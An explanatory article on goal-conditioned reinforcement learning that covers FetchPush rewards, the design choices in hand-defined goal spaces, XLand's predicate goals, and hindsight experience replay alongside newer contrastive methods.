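# Hand-defined goal spaces and the limits of reward specification in multi-goal reinforcement learning

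## Reinforcement learning with more than one goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In its textbook form, the reward represents a single objective, such as winning a particular game. Multi-goal reinforcement learning, also known as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, trains one agent to reach any of a large set of goals, called the goal space. The agent receives one of these goals at the start of each attempt. In most systems, an engineer defines the goal space by hand before training, along with the rule for determining when the agent has reached a goal.

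### A robot arm and a block

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a marked spot. Researchers now commonly use it to compare algorithms.

At every moment the simulation has a *state*, which includes the positions and speeds of the gripper and the block, and the block's orientation. According to Farama's *Push*, the software's current documentation, the agent receives this information as 25 numbers. It responds with an *action* of four numbers. Three of them move the gripper slightly, one along each axis. The fourth would open or close the fingers, but here they are locked shut so that the arm has to push. The physics engine then computes the next state. This change is called a *transition*, and the theory allows it to be random, so the same action can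 have different results. The agent acts 25 times a second, and an episode (one complete attempt) lasts 50 steps, or two seconds.

After each transition the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. FetchPush offers two versions. In the default version the reward is 0 if the block lies within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal. In the other version the reward is the negative of the distance between block and target. This reward is *dense*, meaning that it changes gradually with distance. An untrained arm seldom moves the block anywhere useful, so under the sparse reward it receives −1 at every step in almost all of its early episodes. Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can gain nothing from such failures.

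The quantity that the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the arm takes 20 steps to bring the block to the target and then leaves it there, it collects −1 twenty times and 0 thirty times. The return is −20 without discounting and about −16.6 with γ = 0.98. An arm that takes 40 steps gets −40, or about −27.7 with discounting. Quicker pushes therefore score better, although the engineer specified only where the block should end up.

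A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. A state in which the gripper is right behind the block, with the target straight ahead, has a high value. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by picking the action with the highest one, which is why so much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating values. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and reward function together are called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

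### From one reward function to a family

Suppose engineers train the arm with the target always at the same spot. The resulting policy pushes the block only to that spot. If someone then moves the target 10 centimetres to the left, the reward function changes, the old values are wrong, and training has to start again. This is wasteful, because the way the block slides doesn't depend on where the target is.

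The remedy is to make the goal g an input to the reward function, which becomes r(s, a, g). One formula now covers a whole family of reward functions, one for each goal. In FetchPush the goal is three coordinates, and the simulator draws new ones for every episode from a square of table 30 centimetres across, centred on the gripper's starting position. The policy and the value function take the goal as an input too. They become the *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | s, g) and the *goal-conditioned value function* V(s, g). In the formulation of Liu and colleagues, the agent maximises its expected return averaged over a distribution of goals p(g):

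J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ], with g drawn from p(g)

Because this is an average, training favours competence on the goals that p(g) makes likely, and whoever writes p(g) decides which goals those are.

With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, V(s, g) is minus the expected number of steps before the block reaches the goal, if the block stays there once it arrives. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives this interpretation and another, in which the value is a scaled probability of reaching the goal in the future.

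The same network parameters now serve every goal, so what the agent learns while pursuing one goal also changes how it pursues the others. The more similar the goals are, the more this helps, and goals in a single environment are usually similar. Liu and colleagues note that such goals have the same dimension and structure, and that their rewards are computed in the same way. For two targets 3 centimetres apart, for example, the arm has to go round to the same side of the block and push in nearly the same direction.

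### Early history

The idea goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. The problem was an agent whose goal keeps changing, like a delivery robot that gets a new address after every drop-off. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG learning (for "distance to goal"), has no reward function at all. It keeps a table whose entry DG(s, a, g) estimates the number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent begins with action a and acts optimally from then on. The entry is 0 when s is already the goal. Otherwise it is one step plus the expected distance remaining from the next state s′:

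DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The agent takes the action with the smallest entry.

*Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper by Kaelbling, describes how DG learning shares experience between goals. When action a leads from s to s′, that transition is valid evidence whatever goal the agent was pursuing, so the algorithm can update the table entries for every goal after each step. With this all-goals updating, DG learning coped with changing goals on an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning, which estimates the Q-values of a single reward function. However, the table grows with the square of the number of states. A world of 100 squares and four possible moves needs 40,000 entries, and a block that can lie anywhere on a tabletop has infinitely many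 exact positions, which no finite table can list.

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, applied many-goal learning to a physical robot. Their architecture consists of many small learners, or "demons", each with its own policy, reward function and stopping rule. All of them learn from the same stream of experience, which requires *off-policy* learning, or learning about one policy while following another. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight ended up close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. Halving the number of steps is a modest saving, but more demons would have needed no more spinning, and Sutton and colleagues suggested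 that thousands or even millions could have learned from the same experience. Each demon still learned only one goal, so a ninth sensor would have required a ninth demon, which would have had to learn its values from the beginning.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection of separate value functions with a single one, V(s, g; θ), where θ is the set of adjustable parameters, typically those of a neural network. The paper's fastest training method first arranges known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It finds a short vector for each row and column, so that combining a row's vector with a column's vector approximately reproduces the value in their shared cell. It then trains one network to compute the state vectors and another to compute the goal vectors. The second network can also compute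 a vector for a goal that was not in the table, so the method can estimate values for that goal too.

How well this works depends on how far the new goal is from the old ones. In a small grid world, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of all possible goals and obtained useful values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained only on goals in three rooms and tested on the fourth, where the policy scored only 24% on a scale from 0 (random movement) to 100% (optimal). In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each goal was to eat a particular pellet, identified by its coordinates on the screen. A network built from the value functions of 29 pellets gave good approximations for five others. Schaul and colleagues call this set of goals a "hand-crafted goal space" and say they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from".

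### What a goal consists of

Besides a target position, a goal can be a picture of the desired outcome or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that covers all of these. They define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal, which the policy receives as input, and R is a *goal-achievement function*, which measures how well a state satisfies the goal.

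Defining a goal requires both z and R, because the same z can specify different goals. In FetchPush, z = (1.30, 0.80, 0.42) is a target position for the block. In FetchReach, an easier task from the same collection in which the arm only has to move its gripper to a target, the same z is a target position for the gripper. The goals differ because R compares z with a different part of the state, selected by what later sections call the goal mapping. R also sets the tolerance, which is how close to the target the block or gripper must be. Tightening it from 5 centimetres to 5 millimetres would make the goal much harder without changing z.

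An achievement function without a representation is no better. The arm would receive rewards for some target without knowing which one, so at best it could learn a compromise, perhaps always pushing the block towards the middle of the table.

Colas and colleagues describe a goal's meaning as coming jointly from the achievement function, which defines what the world looks like when the agent has succeeded, and the policy, which is the way to get there. But the agent learns its policy from the rewards that R computes. If an engineer writes an R that measures the wrong feature of the state, the agent will learn to treat z as the goal of producing that feature, and it may become very good at producing it.

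### Goals, tasks and who sets them

A goal is narrower than a task. Colas and colleagues define a task as a complete Markov decision process. Multi-task learning trains an agent on several tasks, which can differ in any respect, while in multi-goal learning only the reward function varies. Schaul and colleagues draw the same distinction. Moving the target changes only the goal, but replacing the block with a puck on a long slippery table, as another Fetch exercise does, changes the task because the same push now has a different effect. Many papers use the two words more loosely, but the difference matters in practice because Kaelbling's all-goals update is valid only because the step from s to s′ would have been the same whatever the goal, which is no longer true when the physics differs between problems.

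In the standard multi-goal problem, as Colas and colleagues describe it, engineers define the goals and reward functions in advance, and the experimenter then assigns goals to the agent. An *autotelic* agent, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), instead sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Researchers usually model such agents on young children at play. Besides learning how to reach goals, a fully autotelic agent would have to learn how to represent them, which goals its goal space contains, which to practise next, and how to score its own success.

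In practice, Colas and colleagues use "autotelic" more broadly, for any agent that selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied everything else. A Fetch arm that picked its own targets from the engineer's 30-centimetre square would qualify, although it could only pick places for the block. The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a reinforcement learning program, chooses at the start of each episode how to balance external reward against a bonus that it generates for itself. Its designers did not present this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues observe that it counts as such if the choosing mechanism is considered part of the agent. Agent57 is then autotelic without any change to its code. Asking who supplied each part of the goal space is therefore more informative than asking whether an agent is autotelic.

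It is also not obvious that engineers should hand every part of the goal space over to the agent. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for what people need, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They prefer agents that choose their own goals but let people influence, through teaching, how they represent or select those goals. If they are right, some outside control over the goal space is worth keeping even when better learning methods make it unnecessary.

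For now, engineers mostly have that control. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that most goal-conditioned methods still work with pre-specified goals, and the robotics paper *ACDC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward as FetchPush did in 2018, 0 within a tolerance of the target and −1 outside it. Schaul and colleagues set aside the questions of who decides what can be a goal and how that decision affects both what the agent can learn to do and the people who want something done. Those questions remain open.

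## What a designer fixes when defining a goal space

To define a goal space like the one in FetchPush, a designer has to decide which features of the state a goal refers to, which values of those features are valid goals, how to measure the distance between a result and a goal, how small that distance must be for the goal to count as reached, and how often each goal comes up in training.

### The five choices

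The *goal mapping* φ takes a state and returns the goal that the agent has achieved in it. In FetchPush, φ selects the block's three coordinates from the 25 numbers that the agent observes. The software stores these coordinates as the *achieved goal*, next to the *desired goal* that the agent received at the start of the episode. A goal mapping could also compute the height of a tower of blocks or condense a camera image into a short list of numbers.

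The *range* is the set of valid goals. Farama's documentation sets no limits on the three goal coordinates, so a target below the floor would have the right format. However, the simulator only produces targets within its 30-centimetre square and at a height of 0.42, where a block rests on the table. According to Colas and colleagues, most goal spaces are similar in that every point inside some boundary is a valid goal.

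That is safe on an empty table, but other goal spaces contain impossible goals. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for goal-conditioned agents, includes a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. Each press changes the colour of the button and its neighbours, and the goal is a pattern of colours. The arm can produce any pattern on grids of 3×3, 4×5 and 4×6 buttons, but only some patterns on a 4×4 grid, so Park and colleagues had to make sure that each test goal was solvable.

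The *distance* d measures how far the achieved goal is from the desired one. For positions, designers usually use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Other goals need other measures. In OGBench's drawing task, Powderworld, the goal is a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and the distance is the number of goal pixels for which the agent's picture has no identical pixel at the same position or up to one pixel away.

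The *tolerance* ε is the largest distance at which a goal still counts as reached. FetchPush needs one because the block would almost never stop at exactly the right coordinates. But a tolerance also makes some goals trivial. The simulator picks the block's starting position and the target independently, and given the documented ranges, the block starts within the 5-centimetre tolerance in about 7% of episodes. *ACDC* reports success rates of 9% and 7% on FetchPush for two standard algorithms with no special method for handling sparse rewards, which is about what an arm that never touched the block would score.

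The *goal distribution* p(g) determines how often each goal comes up. FetchPush draws its targets uniformly from the square. A good choice of distribution can make a task easier to learn. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm has to grasp a block and carry it to a target on the table or in the air above it. Earlier researchers had started some training episodes with the block already in the gripper, but with this mixture of targets, Plappert and colleagues no longer had to. The goals used for testing can also differ from those used in training. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) trains a simulated humanoid to walk to targets 1 to 5 metres away but tests it only on targets at 5 metres.

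The goal mapping, the distance and the tolerance together make up the standard sparse reward. With s′ for the state that follows the action, it is:

r = 0 if d(φ(s′), g) ≤ ε, and r = −1 otherwise

The range and the distribution don't appear in this formula, but they determine which goals g the agent practises. Some systems give 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This adds 1 to the reward of every step, so the ranking of policies stays the same if all episodes have the same length.

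### FetchPush in numbers

Suppose the block lies at (1.30, 0.75, 0.42), in metres, and the goal is (1.33, 0.78, 0.42). The two points are at the same height and differ by 3 centimetres along each horizontal axis, so the distance between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 centimetres. The goal counts as reached, and the reward is 0. If the goal is instead (1.34, 0.79, 0.42), which is 1.4 centimetres farther away, the distance is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 centimetres, and the reward is −1. Moving the original goal closer to the block, or even onto it, would not change the reward, because 0 is the maximum.

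Many other facts about the scene make no difference to the reward either:

- **The block's rotation.** The block can end up on any of its sides. Plappert and colleagues note that trained arms usually move it by a mixture of pushing and rolling.
- **The block's speed.** A block that is shooting past the target earns a reward of 0 for as long as it is within 5 centimetres. Speed still matters indirectly, because the reward drops back to −1 once the block has slid out of the circle.
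- **The path.** A detour costs the arm only the extra time it takes.
- **The force.** The agent's 25 numbers don't even include a measurement of it.
- **Everything else.** If someone added a glass of water to the table, the arm could knock it over without losing any reward.

The dense version of the reward depends on the same three coordinates, so it leaves out the same things.

The software would allow a designer to include more. Its reward function takes the achieved goal, the desired goal and a third input for additional information, such as other data from the simulation. A designer could use the third input to penalise hard pushes, for example. Plappert and colleagues require only that the extra information doesn't depend on the goal, so that researchers can recompute the reward for a recorded step with a different goal. *Hindsight relabelling* relies on this, because it reuses a recorded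 episode as if the goal had been something the agent achieved.

### Poses, pens and fingertips

The other three Fetch tasks have the same kind of goal as FetchPush, a position with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. Plappert and colleagues also created tasks with more demanding goals for a simulated Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robotic hand with 24 joints. In one, the hand has to turn a block on its palm into a target pose. The goal consists of seven numbers, three for the position and four for the rotation.

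There is no natural way to convert between centimetres and degrees, so the sparse reward tests position and rotation separately. The block must be within 1 centimetre of the target position and within 0.1 radian (about 5.7 degrees) of the target rotation. A dense reward that added the two errors would have to weight one against the other, and this weighting would determine whether the hand gained more reward by correcting the position or the rotation.

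The block task comes in four variants. In three of them the goal has no target position, so the block can lie anywhere on the hand as long as it is turned the right way. In the simplest of these, the goal is a turn about one of the block's axes, while in the hardest it can be any rotation in space. The fourth variant, called Full, also includes a target position. The hand, the block and the physics are the same in all four, so the variants differ in difficulty because of their goal spaces.

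For a similar task with a pen, the designers relaxed the position tolerance to 5 centimetres and ignored rotation about the pen's long axis. Ignoring that rotation makes sense for an ordinary pen, which writes equally well however it is rolled, but it would be a mistake for a chisel-tipped marker because the angle of the tip changes the line.

The designer also chooses how to combine several errors into one test of success. In HandReach, the goal is a target position for each of the five fingertips, 15 numbers in all, and the hand succeeds if the *mean* distance between fingertips and targets is below 1 centimetre. One fingertip can therefore be almost 5 centimetres off if the other four are exactly in place. If the rule used the largest distance instead, every fingertip would have to be within 1 centimetre.

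### Four kinds of goal

In all of these tasks, a goal is a set of target values for certain features of the state. Colas and colleagues distinguish this from three other kinds of goal, each of which needs a different form of reward.

| Kind of goal | What the agent receives | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | The number i of one objective out of N | Rᵢ(s), a separate function for each objective | Reach a guitar, or reach a key |
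| Target features | Target values g for φ(s) | Falls with the distance d(φ(s), g), or depends only on whether the distance is within ε | Put the block at these coordinates |
| Yes-or-no condition | A formula or a sentence | One value if the state meets the condition, another if not | "put the cylinder in the drawer" |
| Weighting of objectives | Weights β₁, …, β_N | β₁R₁(s) + … + β_N R_N(s) | Agent57's balance between external reward and its own bonus |

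A list of goals is the simplest goal space to define, but the designer has to write a reward function for every entry. The numbering is also arbitrary, so entries 3 and 4 might be nearly the same objective or have nothing in common, unlike two targets with similar coordinates.

Yes-or-no conditions can express goals that no single set of target values would capture. Many different states satisfy "Grow any blue object", another example from Colas and colleagues. However, the test behind such a condition may be a distance check. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026), a robot arm is instructed to pick up the block and move it to the target location. The logical formula for success checks whether the block is within 5 centimetres of the target, as in FetchPush.

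Unlike the other kinds of goals, a weighting of objectives can never be completed. A robot given weights of 0.7 for walking fast and 0.3 for saving energy could do better or worse, but no state would count as achieving the goal. Such goals need no tolerance, but the designer has to choose the objectives and a scale for each, since doubling the scale of one objective has the same effect as doubling its weight.

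### XLand

A hand-defined goal space can be large. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where up to three players move among cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Its goals are yes-or-no conditions built from *predicates*, simple statements that are either true (1) or false (0) in a given state. Each predicate applies one of four relations (near, on, seeing or holding) to objects, players or floors, and can be negated.

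A goal in XLand is a list of options, each of which is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. The player receives a reward of 1 at every moment in which at least one option is fully satisfied, and 0 otherwise. If φᵢⱼ stands for predicate j of option i (here φ is a single predicate and not the goal mapping), the reward is:

r(s) = max over i of [ min over j of φᵢⱼ(s) ]

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if this holds for any of the options. Stooke and colleagues give an example with two options:

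1. Hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere.
2. Be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere.

A player who stands next to the yellow sphere while holding the purple one satisfies option 1 and gets a reward of 1. If the player then drops the purple sphere, option 1 fails, but the reward stays at 1 if an empty-handed opponent is in view, because that satisfies option 2. The reward falls to 0 when that opponent picks up the yellow sphere.

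This scheme can express whole games such as hide-and-seek, where the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is not to be seen. The number of possible goals grows very fast with the number of predicates. For example, 100 predicates can form 161,700 different options of three predicates each, and about 13 billion goals that consist of two such options. No engineer could write that many reward functions by hand, but in XLand the formula above computes the reward for any combination.

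Stooke and colleagues point out that options of this form can express any Boolean formula, meaning any combination of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". But the statements come from a fixed list. The simulation tracks every object's orientation and speed, but none of the four relations refers to either. A player can therefore have the goal of holding a pyramid, but not of turning it upside down. The designers also had to decide how close "near" is, so XLand has a tolerance as well, although it doesn't appear in the formula.

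### How common hand-defined goal spaces are

Colas and colleagues classify 27 systems in which agents choose their own goals. In 12 of them, including XLand and Agent57, engineers supplied both the goal representation and the reward function. In 9 others, the agent learned the representation, usually by compressing images, but engineers still supplied the reward function. Only 6 systems learned both. Engineers therefore wrote the reward function for 21 of the 27 systems, even though these were the agents with the most freedom over their goals.

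This count includes no systems from after 2021. It also leaves out systems in which an experimenter assigns the goals. Engineers normally define the whole goal space in those systems, so the share of hand-defined goal spaces in multi-goal learning as a whole was probably higher than in the table.

Recent work on robot manipulation still uses the Fetch tasks with their original goals. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) trains on all four tasks, with a threshold of 0.05 metres and rewards of 0 and −1. *Planning for Change* (2026) trains on two, FetchPush and FetchPickAndPlace. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026) also uses FetchPickAndPlace, although an existing algorithm already solves it about 97% of the time. The paper compares how quickly different methods reach that level, and a familiar, unchanging goal space helps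 with this comparison.

Newer methods do without some of the five choices. In *contrastive reinforcement learning*, the agent gets no reward. It learns to distinguish the states that followed a given action from states in other episodes, and uses this to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues built JaxGCRL, a benchmark for such methods in which robots walk, push objects and find their way through mazes. The contrastive agents learn without a distance or a tolerance, but measuring their success requires both. The benchmark's designers set the tolerance for each task by hand, from 0.05 for the tip of a small robot arm to 0.5 for a four-legged walker. They also set the goal distribution, which for the walker is a circle of radius 10 around its starting point. They list the reliance on a known goal distribution as a limitation, along with the difficulty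 of defining goals that a single state can't easily express.

Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, present a contrastive method that uses no reward function, yet equalled or beat a standard algorithm with hand-crafted dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. The method still needs a target, which in their experiments is a single goal fixed beforehand for each task. Their comparison of "goal engineering" with reward engineering is fair, because the designer no longer has to work out how to reward progress but must still describe the desired result in a form the agent can use.

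Other contrastive methods keep different parts of the usual setup. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026) draws a goal from a distribution p(g) at the start of each episode, as FetchPush does. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy in contrastive learning normally still receives the goal's raw coordinates. It replaces them with a direction in a space the agent has learned, which changes how the policy receives a goal but not who chooses it.

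OGBench goes furthest in removing the goal mapping. During training, a goal is a complete state, with every joint angle and every object's position and rotation, so φ returns the state unchanged. Park and colleagues chose this so that agents could learn from recordings of any kind, without an engineer having to say which features matter. The designers still decide which features matter in the tests, where each task has five goals picked in advance and its own rule for success. In the mazes, only the robot's location counts. In the tasks with cubes, only the cubes' positions count, so a cube in the right place passes even if it is turned the wrong way. The agent still receives the complete goal state in these tests, including the features that don't count. OGBench also has a version of each movement and manipulation task in which the goal contains only the features that the success rule uses.

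## Why goal spaces and rewards are fixed in advance

In principle, an agent could make some of the designer's five choices for itself. Engineers usually make all of them before training, and the case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. An agent with a sparse reward needs hindsight relabelling to learn to reach goals.
2. Relabelling needs a known goal mapping and a reward that the software can recompute for any goal.
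3. A simulator supplies the exact positions of objects at no cost, so the mapping is easy to write.
4. Researchers can compare methods only on test goals that they know beforehand.

Together, these reasons made a strong case in 2018 for fixing goal spaces and rewards in advance. Since then, newer methods have made relabelling less essential, and researchers have tried goals for which no simple mapping exists.

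### Learning from failed episodes

With a sparse reward, an agent learns nothing until it reaches a goal by accident, which can be extremely rare. Blier and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that in a noisy environment, the probability of reaching a goal by accident is proportional to εⁿ, where ε is the tolerance and n is the number of dimensions. Halving the tolerance therefore makes an accidental success 8 times rarer in three dimensions and 64 times rarer in six. In their experiments, a standard goal-conditioned agent could no longer learn in six dimensions.

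Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, proposed a way to learn from failures as well as successes. Their example is a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned something about how to hit that spot.

In their formulation, every goal g has a predicate f_g, a test that returns 1 if a state satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. This test determines the usual reward of 0 or −1. They also assume that the software knows a goal mapping φ (they call it m) with the following property:

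f_φ(s)(s) = 1 for every state s

Every state satisfies some goal, and the software can compute which one. This is trivially true for a block on a table, because a block at any position satisfies the goal of being at that position.

Suppose that in FetchPush the block starts at (1.30, 0.75, 0.42) and the target is (1.40, 0.80, 0.42). Hindsight experience replay then works like this:

1. The arm pushes the block the wrong way, and it comes to rest at (1.30, 0.65, 0.42), 18 centimetres from the target. Every reward in the episode is −1.
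2. The software stores each transition in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience, as a state, an action, a reward, a next state and the goal g.
3. It applies φ to the last state and gets a new goal, g′ = (1.30, 0.65, 0.42).
4. It stores a copy of each transition with g′ in place of g and recomputes the reward. The states and actions stay the same, but once the block is within 5 centimetres of g′, the reward in the copies is 0.
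5. An off-policy learning algorithm draws random batches of originals and copies from the buffer and updates its Q-values.

The relabelled copies are valid evidence for the same reason as Kaelbling's all-goals update, because the goal influences what the arm does but not how the block responds. But they don't help if the arm never touches the block, since φ then returns the block's starting position throughout and the copies reward the arm for leaving it there. Relabelling therefore still depends on some accidental contact early in training.

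The procedure above uses the "final" strategy, which takes the new goal from the last state of the episode. The "future" strategy instead picks k random states that came after the transition and stores a copy of the transition for each. It worked best when k was 4 or 8. At k = 4, four fifths of the stored data is relabelled, and above 8 the results got worse because too little of the original data remained. Goals from random moments across all of training worked worst. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve.

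### From bits to a robot arm

The paper's first experiment uses a puzzle with a row of n bits. The agent has n steps to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern, flipping one bit per step. The reward is −1 until the patterns match. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved it up to 50 bits.

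Thirteen bits have 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns. An agent that ignores the target sees at most 14 of them in an episode, so it hits the target at most about once in 585 episodes, which is rare but enough to learn from. Fifty bits have 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 1.13 quadrillion, and the same agent would succeed at most once in about 22 trillion episodes. Even with relabelling, an agent could visit only a tiny fraction of these patterns. The agent trained with relabelling succeeds because what its network learns about flipping a mismatched bit for one target also applies to targets it has never seen.

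Andrychowicz and colleagues note that a dense reward, which counts the mismatched bits, also solves the puzzle, so this experiment doesn't prove that relabelling is necessary. Their robot experiments are stronger evidence, because the simple dense rewards they tried there failed on every task.

Those experiments used three simulated tasks, the forerunners of the Fetch tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. An episode was a success if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 centimetres for the puck. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks on its own. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped somewhat, but only with sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The radius for sliding was generous, because the targets came from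 a square only 60 centimetres across. A puck that always stopped in the middle of that square would have succeeded about 35% of the time, but the trained arm did far better.

Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, and the arm learned faster with many targets than with one. Training on a whole goal space can therefore make sense even when only one goal matters.

The researchers then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. In the simulator the policy received the box's exact position, but on the robot a separate neural network estimated the position from camera images, and small errors in the estimates disrupted the arm's movements. After the researchers retrained the policy in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre added to its observations, it succeeded in all 5 trials. Five trials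 are too few to establish a success rate, since a policy that works 60% of the time would succeed in all five about once in every 13 sets of trials.

### Lucky outcomes

Relabelling can also make an agent overestimate how often an action succeeds. In a world of 100 states, for example, one action might move the agent to a random state and freeze it there. This action reaches any given goal one time in a hundred. But if the software relabels each use with the state where the agent landed, every recorded use looks like a success.

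Plappert and colleagues described almost exactly this action in 2018 and asked other researchers for a remedy, though they had not noticed the problem in practice. Blier and Ollivier later proved that adding the action to any finite world makes hindsight experience replay overvalue it. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time.

They also proved that relabelling introduces no bias if the same action in the same state always has the same effect and every goal is reachable from every state. This helps explain why relabelling works so well in robot simulators, which are usually deterministic. A physical arm that throws a block across a cluttered table is closer to the random case, because tiny differences in grip or friction change where the block lands.

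Plappert and colleagues suggested *importance sampling*, which gives each recorded transition a weight that cancels the distortion, but they expected it to make learning too erratic. *USHER* (2022) made a version of it work and reported higher success rates in a range of random environments. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased method learns less efficiently than relabelling in deterministic worlds, and they tried it only on toy problems. The bias is therefore a reason to correct relabelling in random environments rather than abandon it.

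### Newer methods

The 2017 results are no longer the state of the art. On JaxGCRL, a benchmark by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, contrastive reinforcement learning had the highest success rate in most environments. Relabelling still improved TD3 and SAC, the two off-policy algorithms they combined it with. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience and so can't easily reuse old episodes, did poorly throughout.

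Contrastive learning keeps relabelling's central idea of treating later states of an episode as goals that the earlier actions led to. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported better results on two pushing tasks than all the earlier methods it tested, without using a reward function. But Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* that the standard version couldn't reliably solve FetchPush after a million steps. Their improved version uses the fact that rotating the whole scene also rotates the correct movement, and it beat both standard contrastive learning and relabelling on almost every task.

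Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, also avoid a hand-written reward. They start from a method in which the agent imitates its own relabelled episodes. They object that relabelling turns an episode that missed its target into a demonstration of something else, so the agent never learns that its actions were wrong for the original goal. Their agent therefore learns to estimate whether two states are close together in its own experience, and uses the estimate to discourage actions that ended far from the original goal. It equalled or beat leading methods based on relabelling. Its goals must still be states, observations, or something that software can compare with them.

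In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) returned to Kaelbling's idea of learning about every goal from every step. Their network, LEO, outputs the values of all goals at once instead of taking one goal as an input. They tested it on a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, such as collecting wood or standing next to a particular creature. LEO ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabelling every step with every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO. LEO beat standard goal-conditioned agents on this set of goals, but not on a smaller set of 136. A combination of LEO and a standard network did well on both sets.

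An agent can learn from a sparse reward without hindsight experience replay, but each alternative still has some of the requirements of relabelling. Contrastive learning needs no reward function, but according to Matthews and colleagues it assumes a mapping from each state to a goal. LEO avoids that mapping by having the software compute the reward for all 512 goals at every step.

### How restrictive the goal mapping is

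Andrychowicz and colleagues call the assumption of a known goal mapping "not very restrictive" and say that it usually holds. This is hard to dispute in a simulator. Treating the complete state as the goal, as OGBench does, even gives a mapping that works for any task.

In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) tested how using complete states as goals affects performance. They trained five algorithms on recorded data from five of OGBench's manipulation tasks. The agents succeeded in 24.5% of test episodes on average when the goals were complete states, and in 60.6% when the goals contained only the features used to judge success, such as the cube's position. With complete states, the agent also has to reproduce irrelevant details such as the arm's position and the joints' speeds. In simple mazes, where the state is little more than a location, success rates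 were almost the same for the two kinds of goal (47.2% and 47.6%). A goal mapping is thus easy to find, but choosing a good one requires knowing what matters in the task.

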